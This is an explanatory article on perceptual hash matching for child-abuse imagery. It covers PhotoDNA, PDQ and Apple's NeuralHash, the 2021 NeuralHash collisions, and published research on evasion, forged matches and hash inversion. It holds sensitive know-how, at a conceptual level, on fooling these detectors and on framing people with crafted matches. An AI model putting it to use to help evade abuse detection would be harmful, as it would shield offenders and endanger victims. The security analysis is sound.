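# Attacks on perceptual hash matching and what they show about fixed detectors

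## How matching against known harmful images works

Hash matching is a standard way for online platforms to find copies of images already identified as illegal. The platform computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of each uploaded picture and compares it with a hash list, which stores the fingerprints of known harmful images. If the new fingerprint is close enough to a listed one, the platform can block the upload, pass it to a human reviewer or report the account. Because the list holds only fingerprints, platforms can use it without storing or exchanging the illegal files. Prokos, Fendley and colleagues describe this as one of the method's attractions in *Squint Hard Enough*.

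Child sexual abuse material is the main target. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the non-profit national clearing house for reports of such material, supplies hashes to platforms and receives their reports. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical survey by the British communications regulator, lists two other shared databases, one for terrorist content and one for intimate images. YouTube's Content ID applies the same idea to copyright, and image search engines use it to find where a picture has appeared.

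Perceptual hashing is also used where nobody is trying to evade it. *MONET* (2026) used it to remove about 21.6 million duplicates while building a dataset for training text-to-image models, and *Dataset Collections* (2026) adapts it to three-dimensional medical scans. A method that works very well for these purposes can still fail against an attacker who studies it.

### Why an exact fingerprint fails

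A cryptographic hash function, such as MD5 or SHA-256, turns any file into a short string of fixed length. Even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different string, which is called the avalanche effect. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped develop PhotoDNA, the most widely used matcher, demonstrates this in *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* using the article's own title. The title's MD5 hash begins with 7b2cc72c as printed, but with 6df033f2 when the first letter is lower-case. Because the hashes don't show how similar two files are, comparing them can only show whether the files are identical.

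A hash that changes whenever any pixel changes is ideal for some purposes. *PP-Mark* (2026), a watermarking scheme for AI-generated images, uses SHA-256 to tie a certificate to one exact set of pixels, because a fingerprint shared by several similar images would not tie the certificate to just one of them.

Exact matching uses a cryptographic hash, and any change to a file gives it a new hash unrelated to the old one. A messaging app that recompresses a photograph rewrites most of its bytes, even though the picture looks the same to a person. Deliberate evasion is also easy. Microsoft describes offenders who escaped exact matching by resizing a picture or putting a small mark on it. After the attack on two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million videos of the attack within 24 hours. Farid observes that exact hashing would have caught re-uploads of the identical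 file but missed the refilmed, edited and spliced versions.

A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of an image, designed to stay the same, or nearly the same, when the image looks the same. The distance between two hashes therefore indicates how alike the pictures look, not whether they show the same thing. In Ofcom's example, near-identical photographs of two different hamburgers may match, but two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not.

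### From an upload to a match

Most perceptual hash functions follow similar steps. First the software normalises the image by scaling it to a fixed size and often removing the colour. This alone removes much of the effect of recompression, resizing or a change of file format. Next it extracts features, which are numbers that describe the image's coarse structure. Depending on the design, these may be the brightness of blocks, the strength of edges, the weights of the wave patterns that add up to the picture, or the output of a neural network. Then the software reduces the features to a hash, often by turning each number into a single bit.

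In an example from Ofcom, the software divides a greyscale picture into a 5 by 5 grid and labels each cell 1 or 0 depending on how its brightness compares with the average of all cells. The labels, read row by row, are 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. Such a string tends to survive recompression because saving the file again changes each cell's brightness very slightly, so only a cell that was already close to the average can flip.

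What remains is to compare the hash with the list. For hashes made of bits the usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two hashes differ. For two hashes $a$ and $b$ of $k$ bits each,

$$d(a,b)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}|a_i-b_i|.$$

Write $H$ for the hash function, $L$ for the hash list and $\tau$ for the matching threshold, the largest distance that still counts as a match. The system flags an image $x$ exactly when

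$$\min_{h\in L} d(H(x),h)\le\tau.$$

Suppose the list contains 10110010 and an upload hashes to 10100011. The two differ in the fourth and eighth bits, so their distance is 2, and at $\tau=2$ the upload matches. If the seventh bit had also differed, making the upload's hash 10100001, the distance would be 3 and the upload would pass, just as an unrelated picture would.

Of the 256 possible 8-bit hashes, only one matches the listed hash at $\tau=0$, 37 match at $\tau=2$ (1 + 8 + 28), and 93 match at $\tau=3$. Real hashes are much longer, so the matching share is tiny, but it grows with $\tau$ in the same way. Each new entry on the list also adds its own set of matching hashes.

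Operators generally choose a threshold by experiment. *PhishSnap* (2025), which hashes screenshots of web pages to catch phishing sites, sets its threshold from results on a validation set. *MONET* found that, with a 64-bit hash, groups of images matched at distance 2 contained copies that a viewer could not tell apart, and groups matched at distance 4 still contained re-encodings of one image, with slight differences in resolution or colour grading.

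Matching must also be fast, since a large platform receives billions of uploads a day. If each upload is compared with every entry in the list, doubling the list doubles the work. Farid describes storing the list as a search tree instead, so that doubling it adds only one comparison per upload.

### PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash

Microsoft launched PhotoDNA in December 2009 (Microsoft, 2009). Microsoft Research created it, Farid (then at Dartmouth College) developed it further, and Microsoft donated it to NCMEC. More than 150 organisations use it, according to a European Commission count cited in Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. Its developers designed every operation by hand. Microsoft has never published the exact algorithm, so outsiders work from partial descriptions and from a copy extracted from forensic software in 2020.

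*Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) reconstructs PhotoDNA's likely procedure. The function converts the image to greyscale, shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels and divides it into 36 blocks of 6 by 6 pixels, which overlap to limit the effect of minor cropping. In each block it measures edges (changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels) and adds them up separately for four directions. This gives 36 × 4 = 144 numbers between 0 and 255, or 1,152 bits. Researchers usually compare two such hashes by Euclidean distance (the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers), but Microsoft has not disclosed which measure or threshold it uses. In practice, hashes vary less than 1,152 bits would allow. Across 160,000 images, Steinebach found that the values averaged about 64, whereas an even spread would average 127.5, and that blocks in the middle of the picture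 tended to have higher values than blocks at its edge.

PDQ is also hand-designed, and its design is public. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced the code's release, the first time the company had shared photo-matching technology. As Prokos and colleagues describe it, the function takes the brightness of the image, smooths it and reduces it to 64 by 64 values. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, and keeps a 16 by 16 table of weights. Each weight becomes a 1 if it exceeds the median and a 0 otherwise, which makes a hash of 256 bits. Since the median splits the weights in half, the hashes of two unrelated images should differ in about 128 bits. PDQ's designers regard a difference of 30 bits or fewer as a confident match.

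Apple introduced NeuralHash in August 2021 as part of a plan to find known abuse images in iCloud Photos. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), its main purpose is to give the same hash to identical and visually similar images, such as a colour photograph and its black-and-white version. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted the function from a Mac and described its two parts. The first is a neural network with 1.8 million parameters that takes the image in colour at 360 by 360 pixels and outputs a list $z$ of 128 numbers. Apple trained the network by contrast, making its outputs for an image and an altered copy more alike, and its outputs for the image and a different picture less alike. The second part is a fixed table of 96 hyperplanes, flat boundaries that each divide the space of possible outputs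 in two. Bit $i$ of the 96-bit hash records which side of boundary $i$ the point $z$ falls on.

Apple's summary describes a match as two equal hashes ($\tau=0$), but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel read the company's technical documents as also allowing near matches. Apple withdrew the scanning plan after heavy criticism, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, for a purpose the company has not disclosed.

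### Evasion, collisions and access

All of these functions tolerate ordinary changes to an image, such as scaling or lossy compression. Steinebach calls this robustness and distinguishes it from security, which is resistance to someone who deliberately targets the algorithm. Prokos and colleagues point out that the published specifications explicitly warn against expecting security.

Evasion means changing a listed image so that it still looks the same but no longer matches. In the notation above, the attacker wants an altered image $x'$ with $d(H(x'),h)>\tau$ for every $h$ on the list.

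A collision is a pair of images that look different but have the same hash, or hashes within the matching threshold. The images must look different because the function is meant to match similar-looking ones. A collision is natural if nobody altered either image to cause it. A second preimage is an image that someone has made to match the hash of a particular other image. The attacker needs only the target's hash and may never have seen the target.

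Finding an image that matches a given hash is harder than finding any two images that share a hash. For an ideal 96-bit hash, whose bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, finding a matching pair would take about $2^{48}$ evaluations, while matching a given hash would take about $2^{96}$. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that NeuralHash falls well short of that ideal on photographs of faces.

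A second preimage lets an attacker send someone a harmless-looking picture that triggers a report when the recipient uploads it. Struppek and colleagues add that an attacker could swamp the reviewers with false alarms. Prokos and colleagues also describe the reverse attack, in which the attacker makes an illegal-looking image whose hash matches that of a legitimate picture, such as a political one, and gets the illegal-looking image onto the list. The system then flags everyone who shares the legitimate picture.

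Raising the threshold $\tau$ makes evasion harder but crafted matches easier. With a large $\tau$, an evader has to change the hash more, which usually means more visible damage to the image, but someone crafting a match has a wider range of hashes to aim for. A small $\tau$ narrows that range, but it also lets a slighter alteration stop a listed image from matching. Farid describes the same tradeoff for images that nobody has tampered with, where raising the threshold catches more variants but also more innocent pictures.

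No choice of $\tau$ removes the conflict, because part of it comes from the hash function. For a recompressed copy to still match, the function must discard most of the information in a picture. An enormous number of different pictures must therefore share each hash, and an attacker can change whatever the function discards without changing the hash. *Perceptual versus cryptographic hashes for CSAM scanning*, a post on the security blog Educated Guesswork, describes this as a trade-off that makes evasion harder than with a cryptographic hash but forgery easier. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends human review of possible matches for this kind of reason.

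The difficulty of these attacks depends heavily on what the attacker has. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the hash function or model itself. If it is a neural network, the attacker can compute the gradient, which shows which way to change each pixel to move the hash towards a chosen value. Struppek and colleagues consider most attacks on NeuralHash rather easy for this reason. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, or work on a substitute for the hash function.

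The distinction between white-box and black-box attacks is not sharp. Prokos and colleagues had a working copy of PhotoDNA and treated it as a black box. They made small random changes to an image, recorded how the hash changed, and used many trials to estimate how to alter the image next. They could do this on their own machine as often as they liked, reading the full hash each time. An ordinary user of a platform learns at most whether an upload went through, and every attempt may lead to a report.

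### Four properties that vary separately

NeuralHash is learned, deterministic and, with a small qualification, frozen, and it runs on the user's device. These properties have quite different consequences for an attacker, though discussions of NeuralHash often treat them as one.

A designer can write a hash function by hand, as with PhotoDNA and PDQ, or produce it by training, as with NeuralHash. NeuralHash was trained to recognise which pictures look alike, and only the list determines which of them are harmful, so a newly made abuse image passes unless it happens to resemble a listed one. A learned classifier, by contrast, is trained on examples to judge whether an input belongs to a harmful class, including inputs it has never seen. Because NeuralHash is learned, attackers can compute exact gradients for it. PhotoDNA and PDQ do not supply exact gradients, so Prokos and colleagues had to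 approximate them by sampling, which required more computation but did not prevent their attacks.

All three functions are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same hash. The boundaries in NeuralHash may have started as random choices, but Apple fixed them before shipping. Hash lists more or less require determinism, since a platform must be able to reproduce a value that NCMEC computed years earlier. Even small differences in how a program shrinks an image can change the hash, and Steinebach warns that rewritten versions of PhotoDNA may therefore produce different values from the leaked version. Determinism also helps an attacker who has the function, because an image that escapes or matches in the attacker's own tests will give the same hash on the real system. A randomised detector would vary part of the check from one upload to the next, for example by hashing several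 randomly altered copies, so a single success in testing would be a less reliable guide to the result on the real system.

Lists of known hashes grow as investigators identify new material, but the function that computes the hashes rarely changes. A new function makes every stored hash unusable until someone with the original images recomputes it, and platforms do not have those images. Microsoft (2015) announced the first update to PhotoDNA six years after its launch, and it brought support for more operating systems and faster detection. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, who ran leaked PhotoDNA code and then discussed their findings with Microsoft, state that their results hold for the version now in use. A new version of NeuralHash appears to have been on Macs since early 2024, without explanation from Apple, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found very similar rates of false matches in both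 versions.

PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash are therefore all fixed matchers, detectors that flag only items close to listed ones and whose function stays the same for long periods. Educated Guesswork suggests that an occasional change to the function would catch images altered to escape the previous version, but Apple could not make such changes often. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) instead adds a protective layer around an unchanged hash model.

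The last property is where the matching happens. On a server, the operator can keep the function and the list secret, and Microsoft and NCMEC have tried to do so through confidentiality agreements. Client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's device before encryption or upload, gives every device owner a copy of the function. In August 2021, a programmer using the pseudonym Asuhariet Ygvar reverse-engineered NeuralHash from Apple's software, as Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* recounts.

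Some systems split the work between the device and a server. With Microsoft's Edge Hash, the device computes the hash and a server compares it with the list. In Apple's plan, the device also held the list, in a form nobody could read there, and the user could not learn whether a picture had matched. An attacker could therefore have all of NeuralHash and still not know any hash on the list without obtaining a listed image and hashing it.

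## The NeuralHash collisions of August 2021

On 5 August 2021 Apple announced that users' devices would check photos against a list of hashes before uploading them to iCloud. Thirteen days later a programmer published a working copy of NeuralHash. Within hours someone else had produced two different images with the same hash.

### From release to collision

NeuralHash was on users' phones months before the announcement. The Register's *Apple didn't engage with the infosec world on CSAM scanning* (2021) traces it back at least to iOS 14.3, which Apple released on 14 December 2020. (CSAM is child sexual abuse material.) iClarified's *Apple's CSAM Photo Scanner Reverse Engineered, Algorithm Exists in iOS 14.3* (2021) reproduces a Reddit post by Asuhariet Ygvar, the pseudonymous programmer who extracted NeuralHash, describing the work. Ygvar found the model behind obfuscated class names, exported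 the network to ONNX (an open format that lets a neural network run on ordinary computers) and rebuilt the remaining steps in Python. A fuller copy of the post, which iHorseHead shared in *AppleNeuralHash2ONNX*, adds that Ygvar left out the model file but thought readers could very easily export their own.

The code repository dates from 15 August, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Vice reported in *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions* that Ygvar made the work public on Wednesday 18 August and that the first collision followed hours later. Educated Guesswork credits the collision to Cory Cornelius. Lightrun's *Working Collision?*, a copy of the original bug report, records that the crafted image had the same 96-bit hash as a photograph of a beagle. The first collision was therefore already a second preimage, though its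 target was not a listed image.

The crafted images soon looked more realistic. On 19 August a commenter on Schneier on Security's *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) said they had gone from white noise to something fairly photo-like in 24 hours. By 8 September a website was showing pictures of kittens that all had the beagle's hash, according to *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), a dated digest of the affair. The website's makers presented it as a proof of concept for framing an innocent person. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) had by then reported two pairs of unaltered photographs with equal hashes in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images.

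### Apple's replies and the end of the plan

Apple told Vice that outsiders had analysed a generic version of NeuralHash, not the final one for iCloud Photos. It added that the function was never meant to be secret, and that the plan had other safeguards against false matches: a minimum number of matches per account, a second hash on its servers and human review. 9to5Mac took the statement as effectively confirming that Apple's system was based on the extracted function. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told Vice that he expected collisions in the final version too, unless Apple redesigned the function before deploying it.

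Apple's two points about the function are hard to reconcile. Its documentation invited security researchers to inspect the NeuralHash code in the operating system and confirm that it behaved as described. Researchers can learn about the final version by inspecting a generic one only if the two are closely related, in which case methods that break one will probably break the other. Apple could have tried to conceal the final function, but Educated Guesswork points out that this would have undercut the company's claims that outsiders could verify the system.

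Observers also disagreed about how much the collision mattered. Educated Guesswork argued that it changed little, since anyone familiar with perceptual hashes expected both evasion and forged matches. According to the post, the only real surprise was that a version of the function was already on Apple's devices. The post also said that an offender could avoid the scan by no longer uploading photographs to iCloud, so the system was not designed to stop someone determined to evade it. Security writer Bruce Schneier was more critical on his blog, Schneier on Security. He thought Apple had looked at the cryptography without considering how adversaries would treat the system as a whole.

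By January 2023 Apple had publicly given up on-device scanning for abuse images, but it apparently used NeuralHash in another feature, Visual Look Up. The Eclectic Light Company's *How Visual Look Up works in detail 1* (2022) reports that when a user asked a Mac to identify a painting in a picture, the Mac appeared to send one or more NeuralHashes to Apple's servers, which compared them with a database of NeuralHashes. The same site's *How do Live Text and Visual Look Up work now?* (2025) notes that the two features arrived just after the scanning controversy, so users mostly worried about whether the features sent details of images to Apple.

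### Steering an image towards a chosen hash

A white-box attacker can compute gradients for NeuralHash because a neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic operations, nearly all of them differentiable. The attacker can therefore calculate how much a slight change in the input will change the output. A single backward pass through the chain does this for all 388,800 colour values of the input picture. The attacker then changes the picture slightly in the direction the gradient gives and repeats the calculation.

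Forging a match by gradually altering an image works only if the attacker can tell whether each change brings the hash closer to the target. A cryptographic hash hides this progress through the avalanche effect, in which even a small change to the input changes the output unpredictably. Perceptual hashes lack this effect, so an optimiser can approach the target step by step. Educated Guesswork gives this as the intuition behind forged matches and leaves open whether anyone could design a perceptual hash that hides partial progress.

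Let $x$ be the original picture, $x'$ the altered one and $h^*$ the hash the attacker wants. In general form the attacker looks for

$$\min_{x'}\; D(x',h^*)+\lambda\,V(x,x').$$

Here $D$ measures how far the function's output for $x'$ is from giving the hash $h^*$, $V$ measures the visible change to the picture, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to appearance. A large $\lambda$ keeps the picture clean but may prevent it from reaching the target hash, while a small $\lambda$ produces a match but may visibly damage the picture. To evade detection, the attacker instead pushes the output away from a listed hash, which is easier because almost any of the other $2^{96}-1$ hashes will do when the matcher requires an exact match.

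An attacker's image that matches exactly on a laptop might not match on a phone. Ygvar warned that a hash computed with the extracted model could differ by a few bits from one computed on an iPhone, because small rounding errors accumulate over more than 200 layers and depend on the hardware. In comments collected in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision*, Hector Martin put the difference between an iPad and an M1 Mac at 9 bits. Apple would have had the same problem with genuine matches. According to Educated Guesswork, the company would need either to make the results consistent across devices or to put every likely variant on the list.

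### The same attack in 2020

Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer had already produced exact collisions in much the same way a month before iOS 14.3 came out, in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2020). They attacked three simple hand-designed hashes from an open-source package: aHash, dHash and pHash. pHash compares the weights of wave patterns with their median, much as PDQ does. They also attacked learned hashes, which they built by reducing the outputs of well-known image-recognition networks to bits.

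For each hash function, Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures so that their hashes matched those of pictures from a different category, such as a dog matching a building, and another 1,000 to match pictures from the same category. They counted only exact matches as successes. With 256-bit hashes and full knowledge of the function, they succeeded in 94.1 to 100 per cent of cases. Among the hand-designed functions, the rate was 100 per cent for aHash, 97.3 for pHash and 97.0 for dHash. A random picture shared an exact 256-bit hash with another at most 0.2 per cent of the time, so chance does not explain these rates.

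The paper calls the changes to the pictures minuscule, which is true of the pixel values but perhaps understates the change in appearance. It reports structural similarity scores of about 0.61 to 0.66 for the learned hashes and 0.76 for aHash. This score compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical.

The results for hand-designed hashes matter because much of the criticism of NeuralHash blamed its neural network. Shrinking a picture, averaging its pixels and computing wave patterns are also differentiable operations, so anyone who knows the operations can calculate gradients through them. The last step, which turns numbers into bits, is an obstacle in both kinds of hash because a tiny change in a number almost never flips its bit. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer overcame this with a smooth approximation. Prokos and colleagues later had to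 estimate gradients for PhotoDNA and PDQ by sampling, but hand-designing a hash does not generally protect it from attacks that calculate gradients directly.

An attacker also doesn't always need to know the whole function. If two images produce the same values at any point in the calculation, every later step treats them identically, so they get the same hash. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer used this to attack hashes they knew only in part. For the hand-designed functions, they only had to make two pictures match after the resizing step that the functions shared. For the learned hashes, a collision inside the network often carried over to another hash built on the same network, whatever method turned its output into bits. But when they targeted the early layers of a network, the altered picture tended to turn into the target picture, which defeats the purpose of making two different-looking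 pictures collide.

Collisions very rarely carried over between hand-designed and learned hashes. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer therefore recommend combining the two kinds, so that an attacker has to fool both with the same picture. They also advise operators to keep the algorithm secret, along with general details such as the base network and the training data. Apple could not keep NeuralHash secret in this way because it shipped the function on every phone.

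### Evasion with and without gradients

Struppek and colleagues extended the demonstrations of August 2021 with systematic experiments on the extracted function, published in full in 2022. In one, they found that minor visible changes were enough to give pictures the same hashes as other pictures. In another, they used gradients to alter a picture slightly until its hash changed, which would let it evade detection. They also changed hashes without gradients, using only standard image transformations available in any photo editor. The group made sure Apple knew of the weaknesses.

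The version without gradients is the easiest attack here, as it needs no expertise and no copy of the network. But Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple’s NeuralHash*, observe that such edits noticeably change how a picture looks, though they keep its content. An attacker also can't tell whether an edit has worked without computing the hash. The extracted function lets them check, even if they don't use gradients.

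Struppek and colleagues present NeuralHash as one example of problems with deep perceptual hashing in general. The results from 2020 suggest that collisions are also a problem for hand-designed functions when the attacker knows how they work.

Bhatia and Meng tested whether NeuralHash had a weakness beyond the one all neural networks share. Small gradient-based changes fool nearly every network, so fooling NeuralHash that way is little evidence of a flaw specific to it. They worked only with inputs and outputs, and started by blending pairs of pictures, making each pixel a weighted average of the two originals. If NeuralHash behaved ideally, the hash of a half-and-half blend would look unrelated to the hash of either original. Instead, on average over a large set of image pairs, the share of hash bits a blend had in common with each original changed almost in a straight line as the mixture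 changed, a property they call approximate linearity.

The construction of the hash helps to explain the pattern. Suppose the network were exactly linear, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be its outputs for the two originals. For a blend containing a share $\alpha$ of the first picture, the side of boundary $i$ on which the output falls depends on the sign of

$$w_i\cdot z_\alpha=\alpha\,(w_i\cdot z_1)+(1-\alpha)\,(w_i\cdot z_2),$$

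where $w_i$ is the direction that defines the boundary. If both originals fall on the same side, so does every blend, and the bit stays the same. If they fall on opposite sides, the bit flips exactly once somewhere along the way. Two unrelated pictures agree on about 48 of the 96 bits. A half-and-half blend keeps those 48 and shares, on average, half of the remaining 48 with each original, which makes 72 bits in common with each. An ideal hash would give about 48.

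This predictability makes evasion simple. For each of 10,000 pairs of images, Bhatia and Meng found a blend that was very close to the first image but had a different hash. Structural similarity to the first image averaged 0.981, although an unlucky choice of second image occasionally pushed it below 0.7. They counted a single changed bit as success, which is a fair test of a matcher that requires equal hashes, but the attacker would have to change the image more if the matcher tolerated a few differing bits.

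No redesign could remove evasion completely. Bhatia and Meng require an ideal function to give the same hash to any two similar pictures and random-looking hashes to unrelated ones. These requirements conflict because one can turn any picture into an unrelated one through a long series of steps, each too small to notice. If every neighbouring pair had the same hash, the first and last pictures would have it too. So at some point in the series, the hash must change between two pictures that look alike. Martin made the same point in August 2021 when he argued that no perceptual hash can stay the same under every small alteration. A designer can only influence how hard these points are to find and how far they are from the original picture.

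Gradients had made exact collisions possible within hours, but forging a match without them proved much harder. Bhatia and Meng tried to match 150 target hashes by searching through blends of 250 pictures. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates, combines them and makes small random changes. Each search took about 1,100 hash evaluations. The best images matched their targets in roughly 77 of 96 bits, about six standard deviations above the average for unrelated pictures. Part of that score reflects the number of attempts, since the best of 1,100 random hashes would match in about 64 bits. None of the searches produced an exact collision, so a matcher that requires identical hashes would have rejected these images.

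### What a hash reveals about a picture

If similar pictures have similar hashes, a hash must carry some information about its picture. This matters for privacy because Apple planned to compute hashes of people's private photographs. Struppek and colleagues found that someone who has only the hashes can still infer things about the images on a user's device.

Bhatia and Meng tested this with ten categories of picture, including churches, French horns and gas pumps. They collected 500 pictures with known hashes and categories, then tried to work out the categories of 1,000 other pictures from their hashes alone. Their method did considerably better than the 10 per cent expected from random guessing, though its accuracy varied widely by category. Pictures with a clear subject and little clutter tended to be the easiest to categorise. However, picking one of ten very different categories is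 a modest result, and it does not recover the picture itself.

The later paper *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) describes the first known inversion attacks on NeuralHash and PDQ, in which a model learns to generate an approximation of the original picture from its hash. This is particularly worrying for people who submit hashes of their own intimate images to have copies removed. By contrast, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, found NeuralHash, PDQ and PhotoDNA significantly robust against both evasion and inversion. How much of a picture someone can recover in practice is therefore still disputed, but the results on categories show that a NeuralHash carries some information about the picture.

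As a simple defence, Bhatia and Meng propose running the finished NeuralHash through SHA-256. Exact matching still works because equal NeuralHashes give equal results. But changing even one bit of a NeuralHash gives an unrelated result, so an attacker can no longer learn anything from how close two results are. In their tests, this reduced the accuracy of category guesses to about 10 per cent, the level of chance, and made near-collisions much harder to generate.

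Applying SHA-256 to the NeuralHash protects the contents of the hash list better than it protects the matching. Bhatia and Meng acknowledge that evasion works just as well as before. Exact collisions also still work, because two images with the same NeuralHash have the same SHA-256 value, a point Educated Guesswork made in 2021 about any second hash computed from the first. An attacker who has a listed picture can compute its NeuralHash and try to match it, ignoring the SHA-256 step. That step also rules out near matches, so changing one bit of the NeuralHash is always enough to escape detection. Given the differences between devices that Ygvar and Martin described, an unaltered copy of a listed picture might escape as well.

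### One extraction, many images

To attack NeuralHash, somebody has to extract the model once, and then each image has to be crafted separately. If extraction takes effort $E$ and each image takes effort $c$, then $n$ images take $E+nc$, or $E/n+c$ each, so extraction adds less effort per image as $n$ grows. Because Ygvar published the extraction method, later attackers only had to export the model from a device, which took little effort.

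$E$ is hard to estimate. Three days passed between the creation of the repository and the announcement, but Ygvar may have spent much longer studying Apple's code beforehand. The events that followed are a better guide to $c$. One person made a collision within hours of publication, others improved the images within a day, and a few weeks later someone had a page of kitten pictures with the same hash. The network is also small by modern standards, so each optimisation step takes little compute.

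Apple could have forced attackers to incur $E$ again by changing the function. It would then have needed new hashes for the whole list, while attackers would have needed to extract one new model and could have reused their optimisation methods largely unchanged. Hiding the code more thoroughly would have raised $E$ without affecting $c$.

Once they have the function, attackers who want to evade detection can privately test altered versions of a picture they already hold, but those who want to forge a match still need a hash from Apple's encrypted list. A reader of Schneier on Security pointed out that the hashes might need to be obtained only once, because people who already possess listed images could compute the hashes and share them. Others could then aim at those hashes without handling the illegal files.

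## Match thresholds, a second hash and human review

One crafted image with a listed hash would not have been enough for Apple to notice an account or report its owner. A report would also have required the safeguards that Apple named to Vice: a minimum number of matches, a second hash and human review. Apple described all three in a document published on 13 August 2021, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). That was before anyone had published a collision, and five days before Ygvar's working copy of the function appeared.

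### From a match to a report

Under the plan, a phone would attach a safety voucher to every photo it sent to iCloud. The voucher is an encrypted record holding the photo's NeuralHash and a "visual derivative", such as a low-resolution copy. Apple's servers could read the voucher only if the photo matched the list and the account had passed a set number of matches, which Apple (2021) expected to be 30 at launch. This account threshold is separate from the matching threshold $\tau$.

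Apple enforced the account threshold with cryptography. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes how a user's devices encrypt the derivatives under a secret key and put one share of that key in each voucher. The server can extract the share only if the photo matches. The shares are points on a polynomial curve of degree $t$, so the server needs $t+1$ of them to recover the key. With fewer, it learns nothing about the key. The phone would also send dummy vouchers that looked like matches, so that Apple could not count the real matches on accounts below the threshold.

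Once an account passed the threshold, the servers could decrypt only the derivatives of the matching photos. They would then check these against the known material with the second hash, which Apple said it chose to reject innocent images altered to cause false NeuralHash matches. Any that matched again would go to a human reviewer. If the reviewer saw abuse material, they would disable the account and report it to NCMEC, and the user could appeal. Otherwise, they would leave the account alone and refer the case to Apple's engineers.

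Apple does not hold the listed images, so the reviewer could not compare a picture with the original. The reviewer would decide only whether the low-resolution copy showed child abuse. That is easy to judge for a picture of a kitten but might be harder for legal pornography.

Human review also limits what someone could gain by getting an innocent picture onto the list, since the reviewer would find no abuse in it. Apple also planned to use only hashes supplied by child safety organisations in at least two separate jurisdictions. In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of client-side scanning, Abelson, Anderson and twelve other security researchers reply that governments can collude and can press Apple to change its rules. That is a serious objection to the plan as a whole, but a government with that much influence would have little need for collisions.

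### One in a trillion

Apple promised that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account would be less than one in a trillion. Its technology summary gives this as a yearly rate, while the later threat model document doesn't specify a period. At one in a trillion per year, a service with a billion accounts would average one false flag every thousand years.

For the calculation, Apple first compared 100 million photographs that were not abuse material with hashes of NCMEC's collection and found 3 false matches. To be cautious, it then assumed a false match rate of one in a million per photo. Apple calls this a margin of two orders of magnitude, but the assumed rate is about 33 times the measured one.

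Suppose a library holds $N$ photos and each has an independent chance $p$ of matching by accident. For small $p$, the number of false matches $K$ closely follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda=Np$, so

$$P(K\ge 30)=\sum_{k=30}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{k}}{k!}.$$

With 100,000 photos and $p=10^{-6}$, the expected number of false matches is $\lambda=0.1$. Nearly all of the sum comes from its first term:

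$$\frac{e^{-0.1}\,(0.1)^{30}}{30!}\approx\frac{0.905\times10^{-30}}{2.65\times10^{32}}\approx 3\times10^{-63}.$$

This is about 50 orders of magnitude better than Apple promised. The margin is so large because Apple set the threshold for a photo library larger than any then on iCloud. Apple did not give that library's size. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* points out that it can be calculated from the threshold, but does not do the calculation. A threshold of 30 gives a probability of one in a trillion when $\lambda$ is about 5.8, which means a library of about 5.8 million photos.

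Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions* questions the test behind these figures. It argues that 100 million photos is a small sample for a service of this size (WhatsApp alone reported 4.5 billion photos a day in 2017) and that Apple said almost nothing about what the photos showed. It also argues that the error rate depends on the number of hashes in the list, a number Apple did not disclose.

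The size of the main sample is the least worrying of these. If the photos were representative, 3 errors in 100 million would put the true rate below about 8 in 100 million with 95 per cent confidence, still far below the rate Apple assumed. The kind of photo matters more. Apple also tested about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults and found no false matches, but a test that small cannot rule out a rate of 6 in a million, which is worse than Apple's assumed worst case. If errors were independent, a library of 100,000 photos would still have a probability of only about $5\times10^{-40}$ of reaching 30 false matches at that rate, so Apple could have badly underestimated $p$ and still kept its promise.

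### When false matches come together

False matches are independent if one does not make another more likely. In ordinary photo libraries they are not independent, because people take several shots of the same scene and keep copies. Bhowmick and colleagues note that two near-duplicates with the same hash would each count towards the threshold if they had different identifiers. They say that a mechanism outside the cryptographic protocol deals with this, but do not describe it. Without such a mechanism, someone who kept 30 near-identical pictures with one hash would cross the threshold if that hash were on the list. At Apple's assumed error rate, the chance of this is one in a million, which is a million times the promised figure.

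If an attacker makes 30 innocent-looking pictures with listed hashes and the victim saves them all to iCloud, the account has 30 matches, however small $p$ is. Apple measured $p$ on photographs that nobody had made to match, so it doesn't apply to this attack. Educated Guesswork calls Apple's procedure fairly reasonable for accidental errors but says it doesn't work at all against an adversary.

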